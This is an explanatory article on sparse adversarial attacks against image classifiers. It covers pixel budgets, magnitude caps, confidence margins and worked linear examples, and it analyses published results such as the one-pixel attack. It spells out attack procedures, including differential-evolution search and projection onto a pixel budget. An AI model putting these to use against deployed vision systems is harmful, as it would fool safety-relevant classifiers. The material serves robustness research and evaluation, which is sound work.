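# Sparse adversarial attacks on images: trade-offs between the number of changed pixels, the confidence of the wrong answer and visual quality

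## Three limits on an attack and how they are measured

A sparse adversarial attack changes a few pixels of an image so that an image classifier gives a wrong answer. A dense attack alters nearly every pixel by a small amount. Sparse attacks have rough counterparts outside the laboratory, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares them to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The attacker can face a limit on how many pixels change, on how far each may change, and on how confident the classifier must be in its wrong answer. Tightening one of these limits usually means loosening another. Measuring this trade-off takes some care, because papers count pixels differently and define the attack problem differently.

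### From pixel values to a wrong answer

A colour image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, one for each of the colour channels red, green and blue, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 (the channel is off) to 1 (fully on). The classifier, normally a neural network, computes from these numbers one raw score, or logit, for every class it can name. A last step called softmax turns the raw scores z into probabilities p:

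pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence can differ from accuracy. The ImageNet classifier used in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had an average confidence of 75% but was right 68% of the time.

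An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class. Some classes are harder to produce than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran their attacks with a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

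Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the network itself and can compute its gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the result. In the black-box setting of *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the result includes the score of every class, while in a harder setting the attacker gets only the label.

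### The limits as constraints

Write x for the original image, δ for the change, and δ(i, c) for the change to channel c of pixel i. Every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not an image. The limits are then:

- Pixel budget: at most k pixels i have δ(i, c) ≠ 0 in one or more channels c.
- Magnitude cap: |δ(i, c)| ≤ ε for every pixel and every channel.
- Confidence: pₜ(x + δ) ≥ q, where t is the wrong class and q the required probability. In raw scores, the requirement is that zₜ(x + δ) − zⱼ(x + δ) ≥ κ for every other class j.

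Many sparse attacks have no magnitude cap, so a pixel may go from black to white (ε = 1). A common cap for dense attacks is 8/255 (about 0.03), or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Croce and Hein also combine the two limits, so that at most k pixels may change and each new value must lie between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε).

The confidence margin κ comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Once the target class's score leads every other class's by κ, increasing the lead does not improve the attack's objective. They set κ = 0 for their main attacks, so the target class needed only the highest score. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, warns that such examples are fragile because any slight further change may stop them from fooling the model.

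The probability that a margin guarantees depends on the number of classes. If the wrong class leads each of the other K − 1 classes by at least κ, softmax gives it a probability of at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−κ)). For κ = 5, this minimum is 94% with ten classes but only 13% with a thousand, because the 999 other classes can together hold most of the probability. How demanding a margin is also depends on the scale of the raw scores. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the raw scores and got 5.8 on average for an ordinary network, against 482 for a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that inflates the scores, so a margin of 5 is a strict requirement on the ordinary network but almost none on the distilled one.

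### Sizes, pixels and coordinates

Four measures of the size of a change are in common use. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed entries, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. Take an image of four pixels. It has twelve coordinates, a coordinate being one colour channel of one pixel. Suppose an attack does this:

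| Pixel | Original (red, green, blue) | After the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | +0.8, −0.4, +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | none |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0, +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | none |

The ℓ1 size is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8, the ℓ2 size is √(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 1, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.8. The ℓ0 size is 4 if we count coordinates and 2 if we count pixels. A dense change that moves all twelve coordinates up or down by 0.15 also has an ℓ1 size of 1.8, but its ℓ2 size is only 0.52, its ℓ∞ size is 0.15, and its ℓ0 size is the maximum possible.

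Real attacks differ in the same way. Xu and colleagues ran two of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with the same wrong class as the target for each photograph. Both attacks succeeded every time, with an average confidence of 98%. The version that minimises the ℓ∞ size changed 99% of the pixels, and its largest change averaged 0.012. The version that minimises the ℓ0 size changed 1.9% of the pixels, with a largest change of 0.65, and its ℓ2 size was nearly five times that of the ℓ∞ version.

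An ℓ0 budget can count pixels or coordinates, and k pixels can contain up to 3k coordinates. Any change within a budget of k coordinates also fits a budget of k pixels, but a change to k pixels can exceed k coordinates, as it does for the four-pixel image at k = 2. The same k therefore allows an attacker more changes when the budget is in pixels. Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable", and results from their own black-box attack, Sparse-RS, support this. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks of limited ℓ1 size, the error rate was 81.0% with a budget of 24 pixels and 38.3% with a budget of 24 coordinates.

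Attacks are still measured both by the number of pixels changed and by the number of channels changed. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its channels change. JSMA, an older sparse attack based on a map of the most influential pixels, counts each channel separately. Carlini and Wagner do not think counting channels separately is a meaningful model of an attacker, though they compared their attack with JSMA under both counts. The attack in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) works on individual channel values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

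### What a percentage of pixels means

The σ-zero paper names MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three most popular datasets for testing robustness to attack. Their images differ in size, so the same percentage of changed pixels can mean very different pixel counts from one dataset to another.

| Dataset | Content | Usual image size | Pixels | Coordinates | 1% of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
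| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 10 classes | 28 × 28 | 784 | 784 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 150,528 | 502 |

Fifty changed pixels are 6.4% of an MNIST image, 4.9% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.1% of an ImageNet image. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes and researchers resize them to fit the network, so the total number of pixels depends on the network used. Carlini and Wagner's network took ImageNet images of 299 × 299, or 89,401 pixels, which is 114 times as many as in an MNIST image. Their sparse attack had to change only about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, so the share that had to change was much smaller.

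A percentage may also be an average over a whole dataset. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier generative attacks, in which a trained network produces the changes, report the average share of changed pixels. Such an attack can change more than the stated share of pixels in a difficult image as long as it changes fewer in easy ones. Attacks that query the classifier repeatedly about a single image usually have to keep every image within the budget.

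### Three tasks that papers mix

The simplest task to state is the search for the fewest pixels:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y,

where ‖δ‖₀ is the ℓ0 size and y the correct class. The result for each image is a count, and papers report the median or the mean. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in general, so a published count shows that this many changes are enough and leaves open whether fewer would do.

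A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k.

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class. The attack succeeds if the label changes. To test this, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which presents an attack of this type, subtracts the highest raw score among the other classes from the raw score of the correct class. The attack has succeeded when the difference is negative.

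The remaining task is to reach a stated confidence within the budget: find a δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and pₜ(x + δ) ≥ q. An image that passes the fixed-budget test can fail this one, because a wrong class can win with a probability well below q. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, divides attacks into a minimum-size family and a fixed-budget family, with no separate family for a required confidence. The confidence a fixed-budget attack happens to reach can understate what the budget allows. Sparse-RS, for example, stops as soon as the label changes, so its final confidence may be far below what the same k pixels could have produced.

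Results from these tasks aren't directly comparable, even for the same classifier. Suppose three images need at least 3, 12 and 40 changed pixels. A perfect search for the fewest pixels gives a median of 12. A perfect fixed-budget attack with k = 20 succeeds on two of the three images, and if it works like Sparse-RS, which always uses its whole budget, it changes 20 pixels even in the image that needed 3. The difference between 12 and 20 pixels therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Their confidence isn't directly comparable either, because a search that keeps removing pixels tends to end up close to the point where the label flips. The AttackBench paper describes this as a trade-off built into the problem, in which a smaller change means lower confidence in the wrong class.

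The smallest count found for each image can be used to calculate the share of images broken with at most k changed pixels, for any k, but a single fixed-budget run can't be used to recover the smallest counts. This conversion may understate how well a method built to minimise the count performs. *Propose with the Gradient* reports that, at standard budgets, σ-zero, which is such a method, leaves between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three fixed-budget runs and counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. The difference between minimising the count and working to a fixed budget can't fully explain this gap, because PGD₀, Croce and Hein's fixed-budget gradient attack, falls in the same range.

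### Success rate and robust accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds a permitted change that alters the answer. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If a classifier is right on 90 images out of 100 and an attack succeeds on 60 of those, the success rate is 67% and the robust accuracy is 30%. Some papers, including *AttackBench*, compute the success rate over all images and count those misclassified from the start as successes that needed no change, which would make the rate 70% here.

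Each figure depends on the attack as well as the classifier. An attack may fail because it is a poor attack, which is why Carlini and Wagner treat attacks as giving only an upper bound on robustness. Both figures need to be reported with the limits on the attack, including the unit of k.

### Image-quality scores

Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Experiments with human observers are needed to determine whether changing fewer pixels makes the changes harder to see. As a cheaper substitute, researchers compute scores that compare the altered image with the original.

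For values from 0 to 1, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10·log₁₀(1/m) decibels, where m is the average squared change over all coordinates. It therefore depends only on the ℓ2 size of the change and the number of coordinates. In the four-pixel image, the sparse change has a PSNR of 10.8 decibels and the dense change has a PSNR of 16.5.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network features, but compares their averages, which capture texture, and their correlations, which capture structure.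 Two patches of similar grass can therefore be rated as similar even if the blades don't line up.

Higher scores are better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower scores are better for LPIPS and DISTS. Which of two images is rated closer to the original can depend on the score used. *XSPA* (2026) compares an attack that arranges its changes in an X shape with a rival that has the same magnitude cap and changes almost the same share of pixels, about 1%. The X-shaped attack did better on SSIM and LPIPS but worse on PSNR.

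## What theory predicts when pixels, magnitude and confidence are limited together

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can derive an exact formula for how the three limits interact. The formula doesn't hold for deep networks, but it gives a prediction to test them against.

### A linear classifier with five coordinates

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let g(x) = wᵀx + b be the score gap, the correct class's raw score minus the wrong class's, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The classifier is right when g is positive, and softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(g)).

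Moving coordinate i by δᵢ changes the gap by wᵢδᵢ, whatever the attacker does to the other coordinates. Under a magnitude cap of ε, one coordinate can therefore lower the gap by at most ε|wᵢ|. An attacker with a budget of k coordinates should pick the k with the largest absolute weights. If Sₖ is the sum of those k weights, the attack can reach a confidence margin κ exactly when

ε · Sₖ ≥ g(x) + κ.

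At κ = 0 equality only produces a tie, so a change of label needs slightly more.

Suppose the absolute weights are 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the clean gap is 2.2 (about 90% confidence in the right class), and every coordinate has room for a full step of ε. Changing the label requires lowering the gap by just over 2.2, and reaching about 90% confidence in the wrong class requires lowering it by 4.4, to −2.2.

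| Coordinates changed (k) | Sum of the k largest weights | Confidence in the wrong class, ε = 1 | Confidence in the wrong class, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 45% | 23% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 97% | 65% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 98% | 69% |

At ε = 1, two changes flip the answer and three raise the confidence in the wrong answer above 90%. At ε = 0.5, flipping the answer takes three changes, and even all five don't raise the confidence to 90%.

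Each extra coordinate shifts the gap by less than the one before, because the attacker has already used the larger weights. The gain in probability can still grow at first, because softmax is steepest around 50%. At ε = 0.5, the first change adds 13 percentage points and the second adds 17. Once the label has flipped, the smaller weights and the flattening of softmax both reduce the gain from each change. At ε = 1, the fourth and fifth changes together add only about 5 points.

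The inequality also gives the trade-off between the number of changed coordinates and the size of each change. The smallest cap that allows success with k coordinates is (g(x) + κ) / Sₖ. In the example, the cap needed to flip the answer is 0.61 with two coordinates, 0.46 with three, 0.39 with four and 0.37 with five. Adding a third coordinate lowers the cap by about 0.15, while adding a fifth lowers it by only about 0.02.

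If ε times the sum of all the weights is less than g(x) + κ, the attack cannot reach a margin of κ, however many pixels it changes. This product is the largest shift a dense attack can produce, and *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) studies this kind of attack. In the example with ε = 0.5, the largest shift is 3.0, so the margin is at most 0.8, or 69% confidence.

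How the classifier spreads its weight matters too. If all five weights were 1.2, the total would still be 6.0 and a dense attack would do equally well. But an attacker would need four changes instead of three, both to reach 90% at ε = 1 and to flip the answer at ε = 0.5. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) makes the general point that a classifier is more robust if it doesn't put too much weight on any single input.

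In real images, each pixel has three colour channels, so an attacker whose budget counts pixels should rank them by the sum of the absolute weights of their channels. Many coordinates also start too close to the end of their valid range to change by the full ε. If the coordinate with weight 2.0 has to fall but starts at 0.2, it can contribute only 0.4, however large ε is. Changing two other coordinates still flips the answer at ε = 1, but with 65% confidence instead of 80%, and reaching 90% now takes all five coordinates.

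### Choosing pixels in a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. Two changes may flip the answer together even if neither has any effect alone, so ranking pixels one at a time can miss such pairs. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even a small CIFAR-10 image contains about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten pixels.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is, for linear classifiers and neural networks, to decide whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output of a two-class model. Every input is 0 or 1, so the magnitude cap plays no part. For a linear classifier, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For networks built from ReLUs,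 units that replace negative numbers with zero, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed set of flips is easy to check, but finding one is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so the problem may still be easy for a particular trained network and photograph.

The problem can be hard even without a deep network. Finding the fewest changes is easy for one linear classifier, but *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that it becomes NP-complete if the altered input must also satisfy a second one. A targeted attack on a linear classifier with many classes has a similar structure, because the target class must outscore every other class and each comparison is a separate linear condition.

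Instead of counting changed pixels, attackers often minimise the ℓ1 size of the change, which *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) describes as the most common substitute. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses the ℓ1 size to model sparse attacks and the ℓ2 size to model dense ones. The ℓ1 size is easier to handle because a limit on it defines a convex set, so the average of two permitted changes is also permitted. A pixel budget lacks this property, since the average of two changes to different sets of k pixels can alter 2k pixels.

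The five-coordinate example shows why a small ℓ1 size tends to mean few changes. The change with the smallest ℓ1 size that closes the gap of 2.2 falls entirely on the coordinate with the largest weight, because that coordinate gives the most shift per unit of change. The change with the smallest ℓ2 size is spread across all five coordinates in proportion to their weights, as 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

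But the ℓ1 solution needs a change of 2.2 / 2.0 = 1.1, and no pixel value can move by more than 1. The attacker has to stop at 1 and move the second coordinate by 0.125 to get the remaining shift of 0.2. Sparse attacks hit this limit much more often than dense ones because they rely on large changes. Modas and colleagues tested the effect of this limit with ℓ1-DeepFool, an attack that ignores the valid range while it searches. It fooled an ImageNet classifier almost every time, changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the results to valid pixel values, the success rate fell to 13%.

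Their own attack, SparseFool, handles the range as in the example. It moves the coordinate with the largest weight as far as necessary, and if that coordinate hits a limit, it moves the one with the next largest weight. The weights come from a flat approximation of the network's decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

Even in a linear model, minimizing the ℓ1 size instead of the number of changed coordinates can change more coordinates than necessary when some have little room to move. Suppose again that the coordinate with weight 2.0 can move only 0.2. The smallest ℓ1 size that closes the gap is 1.37, which requires changing three coordinates, because the one with weight 2.0 still closes the most gap per unit of change. Leaving that coordinate unchanged raises the ℓ1 size to 1.5 but requires changing only two.

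### Projecting onto a pixel budget and a magnitude cap

An attack can also enforce the pixel budget directly. Projected gradient descent, the standard white-box method, takes a step that raises the loss, then projects the result onto the nearest permitted image. Croce and Hein worked out how to compute this projection when a pixel budget and a magnitude cap apply together.

Let x be the original image, y the image after the gradient step and z a permitted image. As before, each value of z must lie between l = max(0, x − ε) and u = min(1, x + ε), and z can differ from x in at most k pixels. The aim is to find the z that minimises the sum of squared differences from y over all pixels i and colour channels c.

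1. Ignore the pixel budget and clip every value of y to its own limits: z*(i, c) = max(l(i, c), min(y(i, c), u(i, c))). This is the closest permitted value for each coordinate.
2. For each pixel, compute the gain φᵢ = Σ_c (y(i, c) − x(i, c))² − Σ_c (y(i, c) − z*(i, c))². This is how much closer to y the image gets if pixel i takes its clipped value instead of its original one.
3. Keep the clipped values in the k pixels with the largest gains and restore all the others to x.

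This is optimal because the reductions in squared distance add up across pixels. The squared distance to y starts at its value for the unchanged image x, and letting pixel i change reduces it by φᵢ. The best set of k pixels is therefore the one with the largest sum of φᵢ.

The cap can change which pixels are kept. Suppose the gradient step changes one pixel by 0.9 in red only and another by 0.5 in all three channels, and both changes fit within the valid pixel range. If k = 1 and there is no cap, the gains are 0.81 and 0.75, so the first pixel is kept. With ε = 0.3, the gains become 0.45 and 0.63, so the second is kept instead. Under a tight cap, a pixel whose change is spread across all three channels has an advantage over one with a single large change.

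The projection is exact and needs little more than a sort, but this doesn't make the whole attack exact. The gain measures closeness to the point the gradient step produced, so a pixel that matters only in combination with others may never get a large enough gain to be kept.

### Why a few unlimited changes can be enough

In the linear example, an attacker with no limit on magnitude would need to change only one coordinate. Moving the first coordinate by just over 1.1 changes the label, and moving it by 2.2 gives 90% confidence. Higher confidence would therefore require a larger change but no extra coordinates. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that something similar holds for deep networks. For a network with m classes, they expect that changing about m coordinates is enough to make the network assign any input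 to any chosen class.

The argument starts from an input x and any other input y that the network assigns to the target class. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function inside each one.

1. Draw a straight line from x to y. As the input moves along it, the network's m outputs trace a path made of straight segments, from the outputs for x to those for y.
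2. Go back to x, choose m coordinates and freeze all the rest. Within one region, an m × m matrix now links changes in these coordinates to changes in the outputs. If the matrix has an inverse, the attacker can calculate how to move the m coordinates so that the outputs follow the path.
3. At the edge of the region the matrix changes. Calculate the new direction and carry on with the same m coordinates.
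4. At the end of the path, the outputs equal those for y, although the image differs from x in at most m coordinates.

Because the walk reuses the same coordinates, the ℓ0 size never exceeds m however many steps it takes, although the ℓ2 size can keep growing. The network's outputs for the final image all match its outputs for y, so if it was 99% confident about y, it is also 99% confident about the altered x.

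The walk can fail in two ways. At the edge of a region, the new matrix may point straight back across the edge, so the walk gets stuck. Allowing one more coordinate, m + 1 in total, solves this by giving the attacker a choice of directions. The steps may also keep getting shorter and converge on a point before the end of the path. Shamir and colleagues couldn't rule this out in theory, but they added randomness to avoid it in practice.

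They tested the method on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer. Since there are ten digits, the argument predicts that changing 11 pixels should be enough. By changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. When the target was a particular image of a 3, the altered 7 matched that image's ten raw scores to two decimal places. Its score for 3 was 9.9 above the next highest, which corresponds to over 99.9% confidence. Many runs failed to converge, so they ran the algorithm 1,000 times. It found no solution with 10 pixels, but this doesn't prove that 10 pixels can never work.

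The argument's main weakness as an account of real images is that it lets every value range from minus infinity to plus infinity. It also assumes infinite precision, invertible matrices and full access to the network. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't apply directly to images. They contrast it with a 2018 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which works with values between 0 and 1. That theorem guarantees only an untargeted example, and only when the number of changed pixels grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

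The same assumption weakens the argument's implications for defences. Adversarial training leaves a network piecewise linear with the same number of classes, so Shamir and colleagues expect these examples to exist with or without it. But the training could still push them outside the valid pixel range, where an attacker who has to produce a real image can't use them.

They suggest that an attacker who must keep values bounded could change more coordinates by smaller amounts, and they list the trade-off between the number of coordinates and the size of the changes as an open problem. The linear formula gives this trade-off for a single flat boundary, but there is no comparable formula for a deep network, so the trade-off has to be measured experimentally.

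### Why a tighter limit can help a real attack

For any classifier, theory predicts that an ideal attacker, who always finds the best permitted change, can never do better under a tighter limit on pixels or magnitude. This is because every change that satisfies a budget of 10 pixels also satisfies a budget of 20, and every change within a magnitude cap of 0.1 is also within a cap of 0.5. Requiring more confidence can't make the attack easier either, since any change that reaches a margin of 5 also reaches a margin of 1.

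Real attacks don't always follow this pattern. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, combined a magnitude cap with an ℓ1 budget, which differs from a pixel budget but produces nested sets in the same way. They ran APGD-ℓ1, a gradient attack, on 800 ImageNet photographs that the classifier ViT-B/16 had labelled correctly. With the same ℓ1 budget, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of them without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 (about 0.13). Every successful change under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed a solution for at least 122 photographs.

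Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited computation available to the attack. A plausible mechanism is that the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. An uncapped attack can use its budget early, on a few large changes whose effect the gradient predicts badly, while a cap forces it to spread the budget over more coordinates.

More searching should then narrow the gap, and it did in a separate test on 700 photographs with another classifier, ResNet-50. A single run of the attack succeeded on 88.7% of the photographs without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Taking the best of five runs raised the rates to 92.4% and 94.4%, halving the gap from 4 points to 2. Some of the remaining gap may come from the software, because the capped runs used a different projection from the uncapped ones.

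A cap helps only if the attack takes it into account during the search. In the five-coordinate example, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 size moves the first two coordinates by 1 and 0.125. Clipping it afterwards to a cap of 0.5 leaves a shift of 1.2, which is too small to change the label. An attack that applies the cap from the start can move the first three coordinates by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33 and reach the required shift. Shirian and colleagues found the same effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a cap of 16/255. When they clipped the changes after the search, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 46.7% of images and FMN-ℓ1 on 3.8%. Searching within the cap raised these rates by 45 and 88 percentage points.

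A success rate measured under a tight limit is a minimum for what an ideal attacker could achieve under any looser one. If the measured success rate falls as the limits loosen, the fall reflects a weakness in the attack and is not evidence that the classifier is robust. Showing that no attack could do better requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the stated limit alters the label.

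## Experiments that fix the number of pixels and record confidence

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the attacker change a single pixel, the smallest possible budget, to any colour (k = 1, ε = 1). They recorded the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Other researchers often quote these results, but the confidence figures depend heavily on when the search stops and which images are included.

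### How the one-pixel attack searches

The attack is black-box and uses the model's probability for every class. There are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours), too many to try them all. Su and colleagues therefore use differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and gradually replaces the weaker ones.

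1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Each is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values.
2. Apply each candidate to the original image and read its fitness from the classifier's output. In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, fitness is the probability of the target class, and higher is better. On ImageNet it is the probability of the correct class, and lower is better.
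3. Create 400 children. Each child starts from a randomly chosen candidate and adds half the difference between two others.
4. Compare each child with its own parent and keep the fitter one.
5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds. Stop early if the target class passes 50% (on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10) or the correct class falls below 5% (on ImageNet).

Because a child competes only with its own parent, the population stays varied and is less likely to settle too early on a mediocre pixel. When the attack changes three or five pixels, each candidate has 15 or 25 numbers. A full run tests only about 40,000 changes, so a failed search doesn't prove that no single pixel would work.

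### Success and confidence with one pixel

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, called AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16, and one ImageNet network, AlexNet.

| Images | Network | Untargeted success | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | NiN | 72.85% | 75.02% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% |
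| Original CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | NiN | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The paper's headline CIFAR-10 figures, 68.36% success and 73.22% confidence, are averages over the three Kaggle rows. For these rows, Su and colleagues took 500 images per network and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. They counted an image as an untargeted success if any of the nine attempts worked. A single targeted attempt succeeded only 17% to 23% of the time.

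The Kaggle test set makes the attack look stronger than it is on ordinary photographs. It includes images already rotated, blurred or corrupted with random bad pixels. On the Kaggle set, Su and colleagues also attacked images that the network already misclassified, treating its answer as the correct label. On the original CIFAR-10 test set they attacked only correctly classified images, and the attack succeeded less than half as often on AllConv, NiN and VGG16. They had modified the networks slightly between the two experiments, so the images may not account for the whole difference. But attacking only correctly classified images fits the usual definition of attack success rate, and the figures from the original test set are the better guide to clean images.

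In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) report higher figures, a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47%, which come from an earlier version of the one-pixel paper. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) overstate the result in the most recent survey, *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, where they write that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". On the original CIFAR-10 images, the attack failed 65% to 77% of the time, and its successes averaged 60% confidence at most.

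### What the confidence figures can show

Like Sparse-RS, the Kaggle search stops early, so the confidence it records is only a lower bound on what changing one pixel can achieve. If the best possible pixel would give the target class 99% but the search first finds one that gives it 55%, it records 55%.

The early stop seems to have taken effect often, since producing an adversarial image on the three Kaggle networks took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average, or 31 to 50 of the 100 permitted rounds. The averages of 65% to 79% are well above the threshold because the probability can jump a long way in one round. In an extreme case, Su and colleagues found a photograph of a dog that a one-pixel change could move into any of the other nine classes, each time with about 100% confidence.

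On ImageNet, the search lowers the probability of the correct class, and its stopping rule doesn't involve the wrong class. The attack succeeds if any other class ends up with a higher probability. The winning class must have at least 10% when there are ten classes, but it can win with little more than 0.1% when there are 1,000. Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence on AlexNet to this objective and expect other objectives to give different results. The gap between 73.22% and 22.91% is therefore not evidence that one pixel matters less in a larger photograph. The ImageNet test also used only 150 images, so the 16% success rate comes from about 24 successes and has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

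The averages also leave out every failed attack, so a better attack can have a lower average confidence. Su and colleagues compared their method, differential evolution, with random search on the Kaggle images. On AllConv, random search succeeded on 49.70% of images with an average confidence of 87.73%, while differential evolution succeeded on 68.71% with an average confidence of 79.40%. Random search probably succeeds mainly on easy images, where many pixels work and the confidence is high. Its recorded confidence is also the highest from all the random attempts on an image, whereas differential evolution stops once it passes the threshold. On VGG16, however, random search had both the lower success rate and the lower confidence.

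Records of confidence are fairer when they include failed attacks. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) includes them for one-pixel attacks on three ImageNet networks, reporting the average fall in the original class's probability separately for successes and failures. On each network, the original class was still among the three most probable after at least 97% of the successful attacks. This suggests that a successful one-pixel attack on ImageNet usually swaps the order of classes that remain close in probability, which is a much weaker effect than a confident wrong answer.

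### One, three and five pixels

Su and colleagues also ran the attack with larger budgets on the Kaggle images.

| Pixels changed | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AllConv) | 19.82% | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| 3 | 40.57% | 86.53% | 79.17% |
| 5 | 44.00% | 86.34% | 77.09% |

Going from one pixel to three doubles the targeted success rate, but the average confidence hardly moves. Extra pixels can raise confidence on individual images without raising this average, because it covers only successful attacks and the new successes may have low confidence. Suppose that with one pixel, image A reaches 80% and image B fails. With three pixels, A reaches 90% and B just succeeds at 60%. The average over successes falls from 80% to 75%, even though the attack did better on both images. The search also stops once the target class passes 50%, so the average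 doesn't show how high the additional pixels could have pushed confidence.

It is also unclear which networks the table compares. In the paper's text, the three- and five-pixel attacks were both tested on AllConv, but the table's caption lists the five-pixel attack under NiN. If the caption is right, the five-pixel confidence of 77.09% should be compared with NiN's one-pixel figure of 75.02%, and confidence rose slightly instead of falling. If the text is right, the small drop in untargeted success from three pixels to five comes from the search or the sample of images, because an ideal attacker can't do worse on the same images when allowed to change more pixels. A five-pixel candidate has five times as many numbers to optimise as a one-pixel candidate, and the paper describes no matching increase in the population.

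Su and colleagues cover a wider range of pixel budgets when they compare their results on the original CIFAR-10 images with those of two earlier attacks. They use a greedy local search that changes a small set of pixels and the fast gradient sign method, a dense attack that changes every pixel by one step.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Success on NiN | Confidence on NiN | Success on VGG | Confidence on VGG |
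|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 | 35.20% | 60.08% | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| Local search | 30–33 | 97.89% | 72% | 97.98% | 77% |
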